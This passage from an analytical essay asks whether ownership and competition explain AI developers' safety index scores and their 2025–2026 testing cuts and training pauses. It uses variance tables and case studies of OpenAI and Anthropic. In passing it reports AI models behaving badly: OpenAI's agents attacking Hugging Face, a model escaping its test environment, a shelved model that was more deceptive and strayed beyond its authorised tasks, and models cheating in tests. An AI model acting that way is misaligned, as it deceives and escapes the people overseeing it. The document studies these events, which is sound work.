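| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
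| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

In December 2025, the American companies xAI and Meta were in the lower group with the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All five scored within 0.19 points of one another, and the highest of them was 0.91 points below Google DeepMind, the lowest of the three leaders. American companies averaged 0.83 points more than Chinese ones, but only 0.1 points more when the three leaders are excluded.

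### Splitting the variation

A standard way to measure how much a grouping explains is to split the variation in scores into two parts. One part comes from differences between the groups' averages, and the other from differences among companies in the same group:

$$\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})^2 + \sum_g \sum_{i \in g} (x_i-\bar{x}_g)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a company's score, $\bar{x}$ is the average score across all companies, $\bar{x}_g$ is the average score in group $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of companies in that group.

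All nine companies belong to the private market under the strict test in the first section, so there is no variation between structures to measure. The calculation requires a looser definition, such as one that would put the three companies the first section called "close to hybrid" (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) in a separate group.

The nine scores average 1.27. The six private companies average 1.63, and the three near-hybrids average 0.56. The next step is to square each company's distance from the overall average and from its own group's average.

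| Company | Group | Score | Squared distance from 1.27 | Squared distance from group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 2.66 | 1.92 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | Private | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| Google DeepMind | Private | 2.01 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Meta | Private | 1.32 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Alibaba | Private | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| xAI | Private | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Z.ai | Near-hybrid | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
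| DeepSeek | Near-hybrid | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Mistral | Near-hybrid | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 5.7 | 3.4 |

The total variation is 5.7, of which 3.4 lies within the groups and 2.3 lies between them (six times the square of 1.63 − 1.27, plus three times the square of 0.56 − 1.27). Structure, loosely defined, therefore accounts for 40% of the variation, and differences among companies with the same structure for the other 60%.

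With only nine companies, a 40% share is weak evidence. Of the 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, six give a share at least this large, so a group chosen at random would match or exceed it about 7% of the time. The three near-hybrids also have other things in common, since they all release open weights and are all much smaller than Google, Meta or Alibaba. Without the three leaders, the gap between the private and near-hybrid averages falls from 1.07 points to 0.39.

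Other groupings can be tested in the same way. The last column of the next table repeats the calculation using companies' letter grades in the current harms domain alone. Much of that grade depends on how models behave in outsiders' tests, so a company's willingness to publish affects it less.

| How one groups the nine companies | Share of variation between groups, overall score | Same, current harms only |
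|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral against the rest | 40% | 14% |
| Three Chinese companies, miscounted as state champions, against the rest | 22% | under 1% |
| Companies that answered the survey against those that didn't | 61% | 45% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against the rest | 85% | 56% |

Whether a company is one of the three technical leaders explains far more of its overall score than its structure does, and no other group of three companies would explain more. Distance from the frontier is an obvious possible reason, but the leaders also have more money than most of the others and have worked on safety for longer. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, asked Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, whether nationality or wealth and experience explained their scores, but he declined to guess.

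The number of close rivals, which is part of industrial structure, could also explain the leaders' scores. The first section's table lists two close rivals for each leader and several or many for everyone else. So the 85% might mean that a crowded field makes developers careless, as some of the economic models predict, or that companies near the frontier have more dangers to deal with. Data from these nine companies can't separate the two explanations, because the leaders are also the companies with the fewest close rivals.

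### Rewards for publishing

The index relies mostly on public information, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For example, the institute couldn't grade what companies spend on protecting their models' weights, because they rarely disclose it. Companies also earn credit on two of the 37 indicators for cooperating with the institute, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that it organised.

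The bias shows in the comparison between countries. American companies averaged 1.78 overall and Chinese companies 0.74, but on current harms alone the averages were 1.48 and 1.37. The current-harms scores may slightly favor the Chinese companies, since journalists and courts document more incidents at American companies with large Western audiences. Still, the near-tie suggests that much of the overall gap reflects what companies publish, as with the transparency scores.

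Chinese law complicates the comparison further. Starting in December 2025, the institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by Western disclosure habits. In its 2026 edition, the institute said that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected regulation, not leadership by the companies. What the law requires should count in assessing how safe a company's practices are, but not in assessing how its owners behave when nobody forces them.

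Whether a company answered the survey also affected its ranking. Meta answered in 2026 after declining in 2025, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh. The experts had other reasons for both changes, including Meta's more detailed safety framework and reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of children. But because the rankings depend partly on completing a survey, they are an imperfect measure of safety investment.

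### One company at different dates

Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its founders and nationality stay roughly the same, but the index is too unsteady for such comparisons. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year, although the same person controlled the company throughout. The institute also added indicators on incidents and military use between the last two editions, and the panel shrank from eight experts to seven.

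Decisions about testing and training are easier to date. Four explanations for a change in them predict different things:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Competition | Developers hurry when a rival gets close, and wait when they have a comfortable lead |
| Capability | Delays follow a worrying test result or an accident, whatever rivals are doing |
| Law or official pressure | Delays follow a deadline or a government request, and affect every developer it covers |
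| Publicity | Announcements come at useful moments, and outsiders can't check what the delay cost |

#### Shorter tests in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, after allowing several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

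Competition is the best explanation for the shorter testing period. DeepSeek had surprised the industry that January with R1, a cheap reasoning model close to the best American ones, and Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", meaning bring them forward. Technology probably also played a part. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. The shorter testing period therefore doesn't show by itself how much checking OpenAI gave up.

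#### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Sixteen months later, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company had never before paused any development for safety.

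OpenAI was under strong competitive pressure to hurry, so an accident and a test result are likelier causes of its two-week pause in frontier model training than competition. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had also grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter.

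Some online commenters whom Liu quotes suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't rule this out. Altman also said he still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so OpenAI gave up little in immediate sales. But it also took on a continuing expense greater than publicity alone would have required. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Many research projects also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

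#### The shelved model

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

By then OpenAI had again stopped training its most capable models. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated digest of a Verge report, dates the halt to 20 September and links it to a model that escaped its test environment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company confirmed in November that it had paused both training and evaluation.

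Capability is again the best explanation, because the decision followed poor test results that reflected badly on OpenAI. Staff pressure and a shortage of chips may have made the decision easier. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had already stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing power. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing a training run, since it can use some of them to serve customers.

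OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship. That model cheated less often than any other in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests the delay may have been useful. However, no outsider has published a score for the shelved version.

#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable. Amodei said that the extra time would go to security and alignment and that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

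This case is harder to explain than OpenAI's. No law required the delay, and Anthropic cited no alarming test. A publicity motive fits the timing fairly well, because the announcement appeared in an essay calling for legislation and came 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's competitive position could also explain the delay, since a company with new money and much higher revenue than its closest rival can afford to wait. That would match the racing models in which a developer with a comfortable lead chooses more safety. Moving 100 researchers takes more resources than changing a date, but outsiders can't check what those researchers now do.

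#### Delays that governments caused

Government pressure explains some other delays in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess it. The government had also made Anthropic restrict access to two models. An analyst who measured only the time between a model's completion and its public release would mistake this government pressure for the companies' own caution.

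OpenAI's behaviour changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026, although it still had the same two close rivals. The number of rivals can't explain that change by itself, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the pauses. Ownership is a slightly better explanation, because OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. But the reasons it gave for pausing concerned models and accidents, and its score in the index hardly changed after the reorganisation.

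Competition may still have determined how long the pauses lasted. OpenAI said its halt hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its delays, like Anthropic's, lasted weeks. A developer with no rivals might have waited longer after the same accident, but nobody can observe what such a developer would have done.

### What a convincing test would need

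A better test would work like the third section's comparison of American nuclear plants that were sold with those that utilities kept. The effect of a change in structure is

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

where *T* is the safety measure at developers whose structure changed and *C* is the same measure at developers whose structure didn't. The second bracket removes anything that affected everyone.

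SpaceX's takeover of xAI in early 2026 allows a rough attempt to separate the effect of industrial structure from other causes. xAI's index score fell by 0.52 between December 2025 and July 2026, while the scores of the other seven companies in both editions fell by 0.11 on average. Subtracting that average decline gives an estimated merger effect of −0.41 points, more than a full grade step.

That estimate is very weak evidence, for three reasons that a better test would have to address. Elon Musk controlled xAI before and after the merger, so his priorities may not have changed. xAI also stopped answering the survey. DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 points over the same period without a merger.

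The small number of companies is also a problem. The eight companies' score changes between those two editions had a standard deviation of 0.26 points. With that much noise, a study would need about 12 developers that changed structure and 12 that didn't, more than the number of frontier developers in the world, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 points, or one step from C to C+. Halving the noise would reduce the number needed to about three of each, so better measurement is more realistic than waiting for more companies.

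Better measures would depend less on what a company chooses to publish. An auditor could record the monthly share of research computing that goes to safety and the number of days testers get with a finished model. An outside laboratory could run the same private tests on every release. Measurement would have to begin before anyone expected the change, because a company preparing for a merger or a listing may already have altered its behaviour. It is partly too late to do this for Anthropic's November listing, because Anthropic published the safety share of its computing for only one week in July, when it was already close to filing for the share sale.

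The reason for a change of ownership matters too. If a government nationalised a developer after a serious accident, safety would probably have improved even under the old owners, since accidents make everybody more careful. A takeover for unrelated reasons, such as a parent company's debts, would be much better evidence of the effect of ownership. A nationalisation that merged several developers would change both ownership and the number of rivals. To isolate ownership, a government would have to buy one developer and leave its competitors alone.

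When a new competitor enters the market, existing developers face more competition but their ownership stays the same, which helps separate the effects of the two. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 was a good test case because it threatened some developers more than others. If testing periods had shortened most at the companies whose products were closest to R1, competition would be the likely cause. OpenAI's reported cut in testing time fits that pattern, but nobody has published testing periods for every developer before and after R1, so the cut can't be compared with changes at developers that R1 threatened less.

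Korea may offer the next chance to study the effect of ownership. From March 2027 the government plans to take equity in the companies it supports, and some Korean developers will probably not get support. Researchers could start measuring safety at all the developers now. Those that win support may differ in ability from those that don't, so the fairest comparison would be between teams that narrowly win it and teams that narrowly miss it. There will be only a few of each, and because none is at the frontier, the result would apply more to public ownership of followers than of leaders.
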